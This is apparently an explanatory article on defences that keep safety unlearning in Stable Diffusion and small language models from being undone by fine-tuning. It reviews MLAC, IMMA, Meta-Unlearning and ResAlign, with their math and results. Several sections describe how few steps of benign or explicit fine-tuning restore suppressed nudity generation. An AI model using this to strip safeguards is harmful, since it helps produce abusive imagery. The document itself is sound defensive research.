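# Training safety updates that survive unseen fine-tuning methods and datasets

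## Why fine-tuning undoes safety updates, and how a defender can train against it

A safety update changes the weights of a finished image generator or language model so that it stops producing harmful output. Some safety updates only teach the model to refuse harmful requests, while safety-driven unlearning aims to remove its ability to produce harmful content. People who receive the model usually fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a small dataset of their own, for example to teach it a particular face or drawing style. Fine-tuning often brings the harmful behaviour back, even when the user's data contain nothing harmful.

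In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model trained on web pictures with little filtering. They generated images from 931 prompts in I2P, a collection of prompts that people had shared online after getting harmful images from them. The share of images that a nudity detector flagged is the inappropriate rate (IP), so a lower IP is safer. The original model had an IP of 0.360, and AdvUnlearn, one of the strongest unlearning methods they tested, reduced it to 0.018. They then fine-tuned the AdvUnlearn model for 200 steps on 100 image-text pairs from DiffusionDB, a dataset of pictures that ordinary users had made with Stable Diffusion. At one pair per step, the model saw each picture about twice. The IP rose to 0.298, which reversed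 roughly four fifths of the safety gain.

The size of the rebound depends on the data. After the same 200 steps on pictures of people and art styles that Li and colleagues took from DreamBench++, the IP was 0.104. The publishers of DreamBench++ certify that it holds no harmful images. Li and colleagues mention no such guarantee for DiffusionDB, so a few suggestive pictures in it may account for part of the difference. Still, fine-tuning on the certified data alone multiplied the IP by more than five. Users can also get harmful images without asking for them, since only about 1.5% of the 4,702 prompts in the full I2P collection are openly toxic.

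### What a safety update changes in a diffusion model

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion learns to take noise out of pictures. In each training step the developer picks an image x with its caption p, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

xₜ = αₜ x + σₜ ε

The number t sets the mixture, from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture, the caption and t, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the noise that really went in, averaged (E) over images, noise draws and values of t, with a factor wₜ that balances the noise levels:

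L = E[ wₜ · ‖ε̂(xₜ, p, t) − ε‖² ]

To generate an image, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which leaves the form of the loss unchanged. Its text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and its denoising network, the U-Net, combines those numbers with the image in its cross-attention layers.

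Safety-driven unlearning starts from these trained weights, θ, and looks for new ones that make a sum of two terms small:

L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ)

The first term falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful content. Li and colleagues negate the denoising loss on unsafe image-text pairs, so that training makes the network worse at removing noise from such images. The second term preserves utility. In their version, it penalises any difference between the network's noise estimates on harmless prompts and those of the original network. The constant α sets how much quality on harmless prompts the developer will give up for a given reduction in harm.

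Other methods fill the two slots differently. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which also trains the model against adversarial prompts, which are prompts optimised to bring the erased content back. AdvUnlearn adds a utility term with its own set of harmless prompts, and it changes the text encoder, where most earlier methods change the U-Net.

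Both terms evaluate only the model's current weights, not the weights it will have after a few hundred steps of a user's training. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the root of the problem. An unlearned model may be safe at its current weights but unsafe at nearby ones, so even the gradient from harmless pictures can make it unsafe. They offer this as speculation, with a theoretical argument that assumes small changes in the weights.

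There is a simpler explanation for AdvUnlearn. Its U-Net keeps the original weights, so the model presumably never lost the ability to draw the suppressed content, and fine-tuning only has to disturb the encoder that feeds the U-Net. Li and colleagues trained the encoder along with the U-Net to test the worst case, so a user who left the encoder alone might see a smaller rebound. But this explanation doesn't cover ESD, an older method whose published weights change the U-Net itself, and which still went from 0.068 to 0.221 on the same DiffusionDB pictures.

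### How users fine-tune

A fine-tuning setup is one combination of dataset, method, loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. The method determines which weights can change, and this varies a good deal between the methods commonly used for image models. The count in the third column is for a single 768 by 768 weight matrix.

| Method | What moves | Trainable numbers in the matrix | Usual loss |
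|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | Every weight of the U-Net | 589,824 | Denoising loss on the user's pictures |
| LoRA, rank 4 | A small addition to each chosen matrix | 6,144 | The same |
| DreamBooth | All layers | 589,824 | Denoising loss on the user's pictures, plus the same loss on pictures of the wider class that the model made itself |
| Custom Diffusion | Key and value matrices in cross-attention, plus one new word | 589,824 for a key or value matrix, otherwise none | Denoising loss on the user's pictures and on about 200 real pictures with similar captions |
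| SVDiff | The singular values of each matrix | 768 | As for DreamBooth, with an adjustable weight on the second part |

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models, and users of image models later adopted it. The method freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains an added matrix BA, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 768 × 768 and the rank is 4, then B is 768 × 4 and A is 4 × 768. Each holds 3,072 numbers, for a total of 6,144, compared with 589,824 in W₀. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the model the developer released. However long the user trains, the change to the matrix has a rank of at most 4, so the layer's output can shift along at most four independent directions.

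*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches an image model one specific subject, such as a particular dog, from three to five pictures, each captioned with a rare word and the name of the class ("a [V] dog"). Ruiz and colleagues found that training all layers gave the best likeness but made the model gradually forget what other dogs look like. They added a prior-preservation loss to counter this. Before training, the model generates about 1,000 pictures from the prompt "a dog", and the user then trains on both sets at once, with a factor λ weighting the generated ones. They wrote the loss for Imagen, Google's image model. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that Imagen predicts the clean image while Stable Diffusion predicts the noise, so the formula looks different in work on Stable Diffusion, though its two parts are the same.

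Custom Diffusion changes much less of the model, only about 3% of its weights. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, first fine-tuned all the weights and found that the cross-attention layers changed most, although they make up only 5% of the parameters. Within those layers, only the key and value matrices take the text as input, so Kumari and colleagues train just these, along with the numbers that represent one new word. To keep the model from forgetting, they also train on real pictures from a web dataset, chosen because their captions resemble the user's.

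This difference in the extra pictures could matter for safety. DreamBooth generates its extra pictures with the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model has had a safety update, the second part of the loss presumably keeps it close to its safe behaviour, at least for dogs. Custom Diffusion's extra pictures come from outside the model, so they don't have this effect.

*SVDiff* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains even fewer parameters. Any matrix W can be factored into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains singular values, which set the strength of each pair of directions. SVDiff keeps U and V fixed and trains only a shift in each singular value. That means 768 parameters for the 768-by-768 matrix, and about 2,200 times fewer than DreamBooth over the whole of Stable Diffusion. *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model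 Finetuning* (2026) reports a total of about 0.2 million for version 1.5. Although SVDiff trains fewer parameters than LoRA here, it is not a restricted form of LoRA. It can change the matrix along all 768 of its own directions at once, which a rank-4 addition cannot do, while LoRA can introduce directions that the matrix did not have.

Users also combine these methods, for instance by training a LoRA addition with DreamBooth's loss. A safety update therefore has to withstand quite different kinds of weight change. Li and colleagues trained versions of ResAlign, their own defence, against different simulated users and found that training against one fine-tuning method protects only partly against another. The version trained only against full-parameter fine-tuning had an IP of 0.028 after full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.084 after LoRA. The version trained only against LoRA had an IP of 0.045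 after LoRA and 0.096 after full-parameter fine-tuning. The version trained against both had an IP of 0.030 after full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.051 after LoRA.

The 0.084 is surprising because full-parameter fine-tuning can make every change that LoRA can, so one might expect a model that resists full-parameter fine-tuning to resist LoRA as well. It probably doesn't because gradient descent passes through only a small part of the weight settings it could reach, and LoRA, which restricts the whole change to a few directions, passes through a different part. Li and colleagues give no error margins for this comparison, so small gaps such as 0.045 against 0.051 may be due to chance, though the two large gaps are less likely to be.

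### Putting the user's training inside the defender's

A defender who wants a safety update to last can simulate later fine-tuning while making the update. This method takes its structure from meta-learning, which trains a model across many tasks so that it will learn a new one quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, the form of meta-learning relevant here.

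MAML searches for starting weights θ from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. It does so with two nested loops. In the inner loop it takes a handful of tasks and, for each task i, moves a copy of the weights one step (or several) down the slope of that task's loss:

θᵢ′ = θ − a ∇Lᵢ(θ)

In the outer loop it measures how well each adapted copy does on fresh examples of its task, adds up these losses, and changes the starting weights so that the sum falls:

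θ ← θ − b ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here a and b are step sizes, and the second gradient is with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation. The algorithm uses the copies only for measurement and discards them after each round. Finn and colleagues describe the resulting model as "easy to fine-tune".

Defenders reverse the aim by looking for starting weights from which harmful behaviour is hard to reach. In the inner loop, the defender simulates a user by fine-tuning a copy of the current model. In the outer loop, the defender measures how harmful the fine-tuned copies are and updates the original weights to reduce that harm. The defender draws the inner loop's fine-tuning setups from a pool, which takes the place of MAML's collection of tasks.

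Turning MAML into a defence takes more than flipping the sign of the loss. MAML uses the same task's loss in both loops, whereas a defender needs two different losses. The simulated user lowers an ordinary training loss, often on harmless data, while the outer loop scores harmful behaviour that the user never looked at. The defender also wants harmless fine-tuning to keep working, such as teaching the model what a user's dog looks like. A model that resisted all change would be safe but useless, so the outer loop needs a utility term alongside the harm term, as unlearning did.

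The defender can change only the weights before fine-tuning but wants to reduce the harm after it. The outer loop therefore also needs the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the harm after fine-tuning with respect to the weights before fine-tuning. It depends on how the harm responds to a change in the fine-tuned weights and how the fine-tuned weights respond to a change in the starting weights. The first is an ordinary gradient that takes little compute, but the second requires differentiating through every step of the simulated fine-tuning. Li and colleagues report that, for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a single A100 GPU could do this exactly for no more than three steps.

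Many methods therefore use the first-order approximation, which leaves out the second part. It uses the gradient at the fine-tuned weights as the hypergradient, and so assumes that any small change to the starting weights produces the same change in the fine-tuned weights. Finn and colleagues already tried this approximation in MAML. IMMA and Meta-Unlearning, two defences for image models, rely on it, while ResAlign estimates the missing part from the fine-tuned weights alone.

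An invented model with two weights illustrates the drawback of the shortcut. Suppose the user's data affect only the first weight, and each fine-tuning step closes a tenth of the gap between that weight and the value that fits the data. If the defender nudges the first weight by 1 before fine-tuning, then 0.9¹⁰ of the nudge, or about 0.35, is left after ten steps. After 200 steps practically nothing is left, whereas a nudge to the second weight would be unchanged.

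If the harm after fine-tuning depends equally on both weights, the first-order approximation changes both by the same amount. After ten simulated steps, the true hypergradient is almost three times as large for the second weight as for the first, so most of the update goes to the second weight, where it will last. Real networks have hundreds of millions of weights that affect one another during fine-tuning, so we can't use this example to estimate how large the error is in them. But it shows that the first-order approximation can get the direction of the update wrong as well as its size.

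### What "unseen" can mean, and who is fine-tuning

The defender cannot put every possible setup into the pool, so the value of this kind of training depends on how well it works on held-out setups, which are used in testing but were not in the pool. Finn and colleagues also tested MAML on unseen tasks, but they drew those tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Users of a released model can choose setups from outside the training distribution. These setups may differ from the simulated ones in several ways, some much harder to defend against than others.

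The mildest form of unseen data is new examples from a known source. ResAlign was trained with prompts from DiffusionDB, and its main test fine-tunes the model on other DiffusionDB pairs. Li and colleagues checked by hand that the two sets do not overlap, so a good result on this test shows that the model did not just memorise its training pictures. DreamBench++ is a new dataset, since none of it was used in training.

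A new method changes which weights are updated, or how. ResAlign's pool included full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, so Custom Diffusion and SVDiff count as new methods. DreamBooth hardly does, because the pool also included the prior-preservation loss, and DreamBooth is close to full-parameter training with that loss. New settings keep the method but change the learning rate, the optimiser or the number of steps. These changes can be larger than they sound, since the simulated users in ResAlign's pool trained for at most 30 steps and the standard test runs for 200.

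The remaining difference is the user's intent. A defender may have simulated only harmless users and then meet one who fine-tunes on exactly the content that the safety update was meant to suppress. In harmful fine-tuning, the user's loss directly trains the model to recover that content, whereas in benign fine-tuning the recovery is a side effect. ResAlign does not cleanly test new intent, because some of the prompts for its simulated fine-tuning came from collections of unsafe prompts.

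Experiments often change more than one of these at a time. When Li and colleagues fine-tune with Custom Diffusion on ArtBench, a collection of paintings, both the method and the dataset are new. If the protection holds, it has survived both changes, but if it fails, we can't tell which change caused the failure.

The evidence needed to show that a defence works also depends on who is fine-tuning. A harmless user picks a popular method, follows the recommended settings and stops when the pictures look right. A defence for such users has to work across the setups they commonly use, so its average result over a reasonable sample of those setups is a fair measure. A deliberate attacker can try one setup after another, train for longer, choose data to suit the purpose, and keep whichever attempt works. The defence should then be judged by its worst result over everything the attacker might try.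 Five or ten successful tests on held-out setups are encouraging for harmless users but provide little evidence about that worst case.

Unlearning has a poor record against attackers. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which as few as 20 steps of fine-tuning on harmful images largely restored the suppressed ability. In their own experiments, they replaced a growing share of the harmless training pictures with sexually explicit ones. Once a fifth or more were explicit, models treated with most of the older unlearning methods had an IP close to that of the untreated model. This experiment also covers users who mean no harm but have collected pictures carelessly. Li and colleagues doubt that perfect resistance to harmful data is possible, since an attacker can treat the suppressed content as a new subject to teach, and DreamBooth needs only three to five pictures for that. On this view,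 a defence can at most increase the data and computing time an attacker needs.

Even that burden applies only if the attacker has to start from the protected model. The original weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 are public, so anyone who wants the unsafe version can download it. Resistance to deliberate attack is most useful for models whose developers have released only the protected weights.

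## MLAC, IMMA and Meta-Unlearning: defences built on a narrow simulation of fine-tuning

Researchers were simulating fine-tuning inside safety training before ResAlign, though each group simulated only a narrow range of users. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) was an early example, on a small language model. Its method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), uses MAML's two loops to make a task harder to learn. Chelsea Finn, one of MAML's inventors, co-wrote the paper. Two defences for image generators followed, IMMA in 2023 and Meta-Unlearning in 2024.

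### MLAC: blocking one task in a small language model

Licences, access rules and output filters lose most of their force once a model's weights are public. Henderson and colleagues therefore wanted the weights themselves to be of no help to someone with a harmful task in mind. They measured that help as the difference between two results:

max_f M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max_f M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Here M is performance on the harmful task, Dₙ is a set of n training examples, and f is a fine-tuning procedure. The released model has weights θ, and θʳ are random weights. The attacker may pick the best procedure in each case. If the difference is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by starting from the released model. This worst-case standard is appropriate for a deliberate attacker.

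In MLAC's inner loop, the defender copies the model, adds an output layer (the "head") for the harmful task, and trains both for K steps on harmful-task data. The outer loop then changes the original weights to make this quantity small:

ℓ_keep(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ ℓ_harm(θₖ)

Here ℓ_keep is the loss on a task the model should still do well, and ℓ_harm(θₖ) is the loss on the harmful task after k steps of simulated fine-tuning. Because the sum runs over every step, the model has to resist throughout the attack, not only at its end. The defender trains the head and the inner loop's learning rate in the opposite direction, to lower the harmful loss, so the simulated attacker starts each round with a good head and a well-chosen learning rate.

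Maximising a loss can go wrong when the task has only two possible answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but it still holds all the information needed to give the right one, and an attacker only has to swap the labels. Henderson and colleagues prevented this by applying the best linear correction to the model's outputs before measuring the loss, which modestly improved the blocking.

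The MLAC experiments used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The task to keep was recognising a person's profession, and the task to block was recognising their gender. Originally, even a model with random weights learned to recognise gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" so that pre-training would give an advantage worth removing.

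The attack used for evaluation was more thorough than the short one simulated in training. The attacker got 50 trials to search for the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers, and had the advantage of tuning these on the whole evaluation set. Henderson and colleagues ran the search six times with different data. With any number of examples, the protected model learned the gender task about as well as a model with random weights. A model with random weights also learns something from the examples, so the protected model was not necessarily reduced to guessing. On the profession task, the protected model learned better from few examples than the ordinary BERT-tiny, though this comparison favours MLAC because its training had included that task.

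The inner loop was essential to MLAC. Without it and the output correction, MLAC becomes an older method that removes information about gender from the current weights, and that method had no visible effect on what attackers achieved after fine-tuning. With 16 simulated steps in the inner loop, MLAC blocked attackers almost completely, even when they trained for up to 1,000 steps.

So the protection held under new settings, but the attacker only used other biographies from the same collection and always fine-tuned existing weights. Henderson and colleagues left new datasets, larger models and other methods, such as training small added layers, to future work. They checked that the model still performed the profession task, but not whether users could fine-tune it for other harmless tasks. TAR, a later defence for much larger language models, keeps the two loops but changes MLAC's outer loss.

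### IMMA: making one concept hard to teach

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applied the idea to text-to-image models. Artists who feared imitation could already use tools such as Glaze and Mist, which add faint noise to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. But artists had to treat every picture before publishing it. Zheng and Yeh wanted the developer to do the work instead, by releasing a model that is hard to fine-tune on a given concept, such as one painter's style.

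Their objective has two levels:

maximise over θ: L(x_I; θ, φ*), where φ* minimises L(x_A; θ, φ)

θ stands for the model's weights and φ for whatever numbers the user trains. Depending on the method, φ may be some of the model's own weights or something new, such as a LoRA addition. The pictures x_A and x_I both show the concept to be protected. The simulated user trains on x_A, and the defender measures the user's success on x_I. Each round of IMMA has four steps:

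1. Draw the two batches of pictures.
2. Take one gradient step for the simulated user on x_A, continuing from where that user stopped in the previous round.
3. If the user trains weights of the model itself, as in DreamBooth, copy their new values into the model.
4. Change the model's cross-attention weights in the direction that raises the user's loss on x_I.

IMMA trains the simulated user for only one step per round, because training it to the end each time would take too long, and carries its progress over to compensate. Unlike MAML, which discards its fine-tuned copies, IMMA also copies the weights. With DreamBooth, the user and defender take turns on the same model. Zheng and Yeh found that without either the carried-over progress or the copied weights, the user could still learn the concept. When they removed the simulated user and only maximised the loss, the model became bad at learning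 other concepts too. A full run of 1,000 steps against LoRA took six minutes on one GPU.

IMMA is close to MAML with the sign flipped, and its objective has no utility term. Only its restriction to the cross-attention layers limits the damage to everything else, and the results suggest this is not enough.

Zheng and Yeh started from models that ESD had made unable to draw one of ten kinds of object, such as parachutes or churches. They then tried to teach the object again with LoRA. An image classifier recognised the object in 1.3% of generated pictures before this fine-tuning and in 45.5% after three passes through the training pictures. When IMMA was applied first, the classifier recognised it in 2.2% after fine-tuning. But it also recognised the other nine objects less often, in 49.3% of pictures instead of 70.6%, although IMMA was not meant to protect against them. In the worst case,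 the model protected against garbage trucks, recognition of other objects fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this as a limitation.

The protection was weaker for nudity. After LoRA fine-tuning on 50 explicit pictures, an ESD model produced about 40% as much detected nudity as the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, and the same model with IMMA produced about 20% as much. Nudity is a much broader concept than a parachute, which may be why it was harder to keep out.

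Zheng and Yeh also tested IMMA against users who teach a model a new object from four to six photographs. They used DreamBooth, DreamBooth with LoRA, and Textual Inversion, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only the numbers that represent one new word. They compared the generated pictures with the user's photographs using DINO, a network that turns images into numbers. IMMA reduced the similarity by an average of 37% for Textual Inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA, and 12% for plain DreamBooth. Similarity under DreamBooth rose for two of the ten objects, though Zheng and Yeh report that DreamBooth also failed to learn those two without IMMA. The protection was weakest against plain DreamBooth, which changes the most weights. This is what one would expect if being able to change more weights gives a user more ways around the protection.

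In all these tests the attacker used the method that IMMA had simulated. Zheng and Yeh also trained IMMA against DreamBooth and attacked with Textual Inversion, and did the reverse. They conclude that the protection carried over in both directions, but they show only sample pictures and give no scores, so readers cannot tell how much protection was lost. They did not include LoRA in this comparison. Their test does give the attacker a different made-up word for the new object from the one used in the simulation, and a real defender could not know the attacker's word.

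### Meta-Unlearning: making relearning destructive

MLAC and IMMA are designed to make harmful fine-tuning fail. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICCV 2025) adds a second goal, which is that a model that relearns a harmful concept should also lose related harmless abilities. It starts from the observation that an unlearned model retains many harmless concepts close to the erased one. A model that has unlearned nudity can still draw skin, for example, which makes nudity easier to relearn. If harmful fine-tuning destroyed these related concepts, the attacker would have less to build on.

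Their method keeps an existing unlearning loss and adds a second loss, the meta objective. In the inner loop, a copy of the model takes one or more steps on harmful pictures H, which moves its weights from θ to θ′. With L as the denoising loss and B as a set of benign pictures, the meta objective is:

L_meta = −L(θ′; H) − ζ · [ L(θ′; B) − L(θ; B) ]

Training minimizes L_meta. The part before ζ rewards the model for still being bad at harmful pictures after harmful fine-tuning. The bracket measures how much that fine-tuning worsens the model on benign pictures, and the constant ζ sets how strongly the defender rewards this damage.

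A short calculation shows what this does to the model. Write g_H for the gradient of the loss on harmful pictures and g_B for the gradient on benign ones. One fine-tuning step of size τ changes the weights by −τ g_H. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so that

L_meta ≈ −L(θ; H) + τ‖g_H‖² + τζ · (g_H · g_B)

Making ‖g_H‖² small flattens the slope that the attacker wants to descend, which slows relearning. Making g_H · g_B small, and if possible negative, pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions. Suppose g_H = (1, 0) and g_B = (−0.5, 0.8). A step of size 0.1 on harmful pictures moves the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 and raises the benign loss by 0.05. If the product were positive, the same step would lower both losses.

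The product g_H · g_B is symmetric, so when it is negative, a step on benign pictures also makes the model worse at harmful ones. So although Meta-Unlearning simulates only harmful fine-tuning, it could also protect against the rebound that harmless users cause, at least while their pictures resemble the set B and their training keeps the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

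Gao and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with three variants of ESD and with SDD, UCE and RECE, all earlier unlearning methods. They made the fine-tuning pictures with FLUX.1, while the pictures for training the defence came from a different image generator. The explicit set came from five prompts for nude women, and the harmless set from prompts for a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found nudity, first without and then with the meta objective. The untreated model scored 97.2%.

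| Unlearning method | Before fine-tuning | 50 steps, explicit pictures | 300 steps, explicit pictures | 300 steps, harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 26.1 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 33.8 / 26.8 | 6.3 / 2.8 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 18.3 / 7.7 |
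| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.6 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.7 / 5.6 |

The meta objective lowered the score in every cell, but it mostly just delayed the return of explicit pictures. The ESD-f-3 model resisted fine-tuning well for 50 steps, but its score had reached 33% by step 300. All the scores are multiples of 1/142, which suggests that each is based on 142 pictures and that one picture changes a score by 0.7 points. Differences of two or three points therefore mean little, but the agreement across six methods is unlikely to be due to chance.

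After harmless fine-tuning, all six protected models scored below 8%. Part of this advantage existed before fine-tuning, when five of the six were already clearly or slightly safer, with scores at or near zero. Their scores also rose less, with the UCE model gaining about 10 points without the meta objective and 3 with it. This fits the symmetry of the two gradients, but fine-tuning on dogs and desks is an easy test for a defence against nudity. Fine-tuning on pictures of people, which users often choose, would be a harder test.

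Picture quality on ordinary prompts changed little. For SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4, Gao and colleagues show only sample pictures. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the protected model still failed to draw nudity, the cartoon characters SpongeBob and Snoopy, or the styles of two painters, while the model with unlearning alone had relearned them. These samples show that the method can work on a larger model, but not how often.

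The evidence for self-destruction is thinner than the evidence for slower relearning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a protected UCE model on explicit pictures and asked it for a picture of a "woman" after each of the first 12 steps. After one step the picture had no human features, as intended, but with further training on the same explicit pictures the model began to draw women again, though at low quality. An attacker could presumably speed up this recovery by mixing in ordinary pictures of people, which would lower the benign loss along with the harmful one.

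### Did these defences overfit to the users they simulated?

Li and colleagues adapted IMMA and Meta-Unlearning to their own test with harmless fine-tuning data, where both did worse than ResAlign. They suggest this is because both methods use the first-order approximation and because both simulate fine-tuning with fixed data and a fixed configuration, so the model may learn to resist little beyond that setup.

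IMMA does use a first-order approximation, since Zheng and Yeh hold the user's trained numbers φ constant when they compute the defender's gradient. With a single inner step, this may matter less than it seems. In the invented two-weight model, 0.9 of a nudge to the first weight is left after one step, so treating it as 1 is a small error. The true error in IMMA is harder to judge because the user's progress carries over from round to round. IMMA's gradient also does not account for the hundreds of steps that a real user takes.

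For Meta-Unlearning, the charge does not match the published method. Gao and colleagues state that they use automatic differentiation to pass gradients back through the fine-tuning step, which the first-order approximation does not do. They use the words "first-order approximation" for the short calculation that explains why the gradients conflict, and this may have caused the confusion. The difference matters because, at small step sizes, the approximation would supply only half of the push to shrink ‖g_H‖² and would leave out the part of the other push that turns g_H away from g_B.

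The criticism that both methods use a fixed setup is fair in substance. Each run of IMMA simulates one fine-tuning method on pictures of one concept. Meta-Unlearning does vary its data by drawing a new subset of harmful pictures each round, but for nudity they all come from the single prompt "nudity", and the loss and step size stay the same. Neither method simulates harmless users. That was sensible when the goal was to stop someone from deliberately teaching the model a known concept, but Li and colleagues wanted the methods to do something else.

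ResAlign's results also suggest that the narrow simulation matters more than the quality of the gradient. Li and colleagues removed parts of their method and measured the IP after fine-tuning on DreamBench++. With one fixed simulated setup and no improved hypergradient, the IP was 0.227. Adding the hypergradient lowered it to 0.183, varying the data as well lowered it to 0.032, and varying the configuration too lowered it to 0.019. On the same dataset, IMMA scored 0.075 and Meta-Unlearning 0.113, so both did better than the version of ResAlign that shared their narrow simulation but used a more elaborate gradient. The comparison is rough because the three methods also use different losses, and part of IMMA's low score may come from the general damage it does, because a model that draws everything worse also draws less nudity. Still, the first-order approximation probably doesn't explain most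 of the gap, since the largest improvement came from varying the simulated user's data.

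## ResAlign: how the safety update is computed

Like earlier defences, ResAlign uses MAML's two loops, but it samples a different simulated user each time. It also estimates how a change in the starting weights would affect the weights after a user's training. Li and colleagues presented ResAlign at NeurIPS 2025 and published the code and trained models.

### Present harm, utility and regained harm

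ResAlign looks for weights θ that make a sum of three terms small:

L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [ L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ) ]

The first two terms, present harm and utility, are those of ordinary safety-driven unlearning. θ_FT stands for the weights after a user has fine-tuned the model, so the bracket measures how much harm comes back. Collecting the two copies of L_harm(θ) gives an equivalent form:

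(1 − β) · L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · L_harm(θ_FT)

Raising the constant β therefore shifts weight from present harm to harm after fine-tuning, from ordinary unlearning at β = 0 to ignoring present harm at β = 1. Li and colleagues found that β = 1 made training unstable, though it might seem a good choice because most users will fine-tune the model anyway. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the IP was 0.160 with β = 1 and 0.017 with β = 0.9.

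For the harm term, Li and colleagues generated a picture for each of 150 unsafe prompts from existing collections. For the utility term, they used 140 harmless prompts from COCO-Objects and CelebA-HQ, which cover everyday objects and faces.

The harm term has no lower limit, since a model can always get worse at removing noise. As a result, the finished model often responds to unsafe prompts with mosaic patterns, grid-shaped streaks or distorted bodies, and it sometimes does the same for harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Li and colleagues warn that some of these patterns may distress viewers. A developer who wants presentable pictures can replace the harm term with the loss from ESD, but this raises the IP even before any fine-tuning, from 0.001 to 0.061.

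### Why ResAlign does not unroll the simulated training

To lower the harm after fine-tuning, the defender needs the hypergradient. Suppose the user runs plain gradient descent on a loss L_FT with learning rate η:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_FT(θₜ)

A small nudge to θₜ affects θₜ₊₁ in two ways. It carries over directly, and it also changes the gradient, by an amount that depends on the Hessian Hₜ, the matrix of second derivatives of L_FT. Together, these effects multiply the nudge by I − ηHₜ, where I is the identity matrix. Over T steps the factors accumulate into the Jacobian J, which describes how the fine-tuned weights respond to the starting weights:

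J = (I − ηH_T₋₁) ··· (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)

The hypergradient is then Jᵀ ∇L_harm(θ_FT). In the earlier example with two weights, ηH was 0.1 in one direction and 0 in the other. The first-order approximation replaces J with the identity matrix I.

For a network with hundreds of millions of weights, the Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, which is too many to store. Software can instead compute the Hessian's product with a given vector x without building the full matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with x, and differentiates the result. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients.

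Even so, unrolling the training this way needs such a product at every step, computed at the weights the copy had at that step. The GPU therefore has to hold a record of the whole run, and memory use grows with the run's length, so a single A100 could unroll only three steps of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The shortest simulated run in ResAlign's pool has five steps.

### Describing the end point instead of the path

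ResAlign avoids the problem by describing where fine-tuning ends and ignoring how it got there. Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a minimisation problem:

θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + (1/2γ) · ‖θ′ − θ‖²

The first part pulls the weights toward values that fit the user's pictures. The second is a proximity penalty, which grows as the weights move away from the released model. The proximity coefficient γ sets the balance between the two, and a larger γ lets the weights move further. Li and colleagues argue that this setup resembles real fine-tuning because a pretrained diffusion model needs only small changes to learn something new, and users stop after relatively few steps.

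They call this a Moreau envelope formulation. Strictly, the Moreau envelope is the lowest value of the sum, as a function of θ. The weights that give this value are the proximal mapping of the loss. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022), an overview of meta-learning, uses the term "proximal mapping" for the same construction.

The hypergradient follows in three steps:

1. At a minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero, so ∇L_FT(θ_FT) + (1/γ)(θ_FT − θ) = 0.
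2. This equation holds for every starting point θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is also zero. That gives HJ + (1/γ)(J − I) = 0, where H is the Hessian of L_FT at the fine-tuned weights. Solving for J gives J = (I + γH)⁻¹.
3. Multiplying the harm gradient g = ∇L_harm(θ_FT) by J gives the hypergradient x, which is therefore the solution of (I + γH)x = g.

The last equation uses only the final weights, so the defender can fine-tune the copy for any number of steps, with any optimiser, and discard the intermediate weights.

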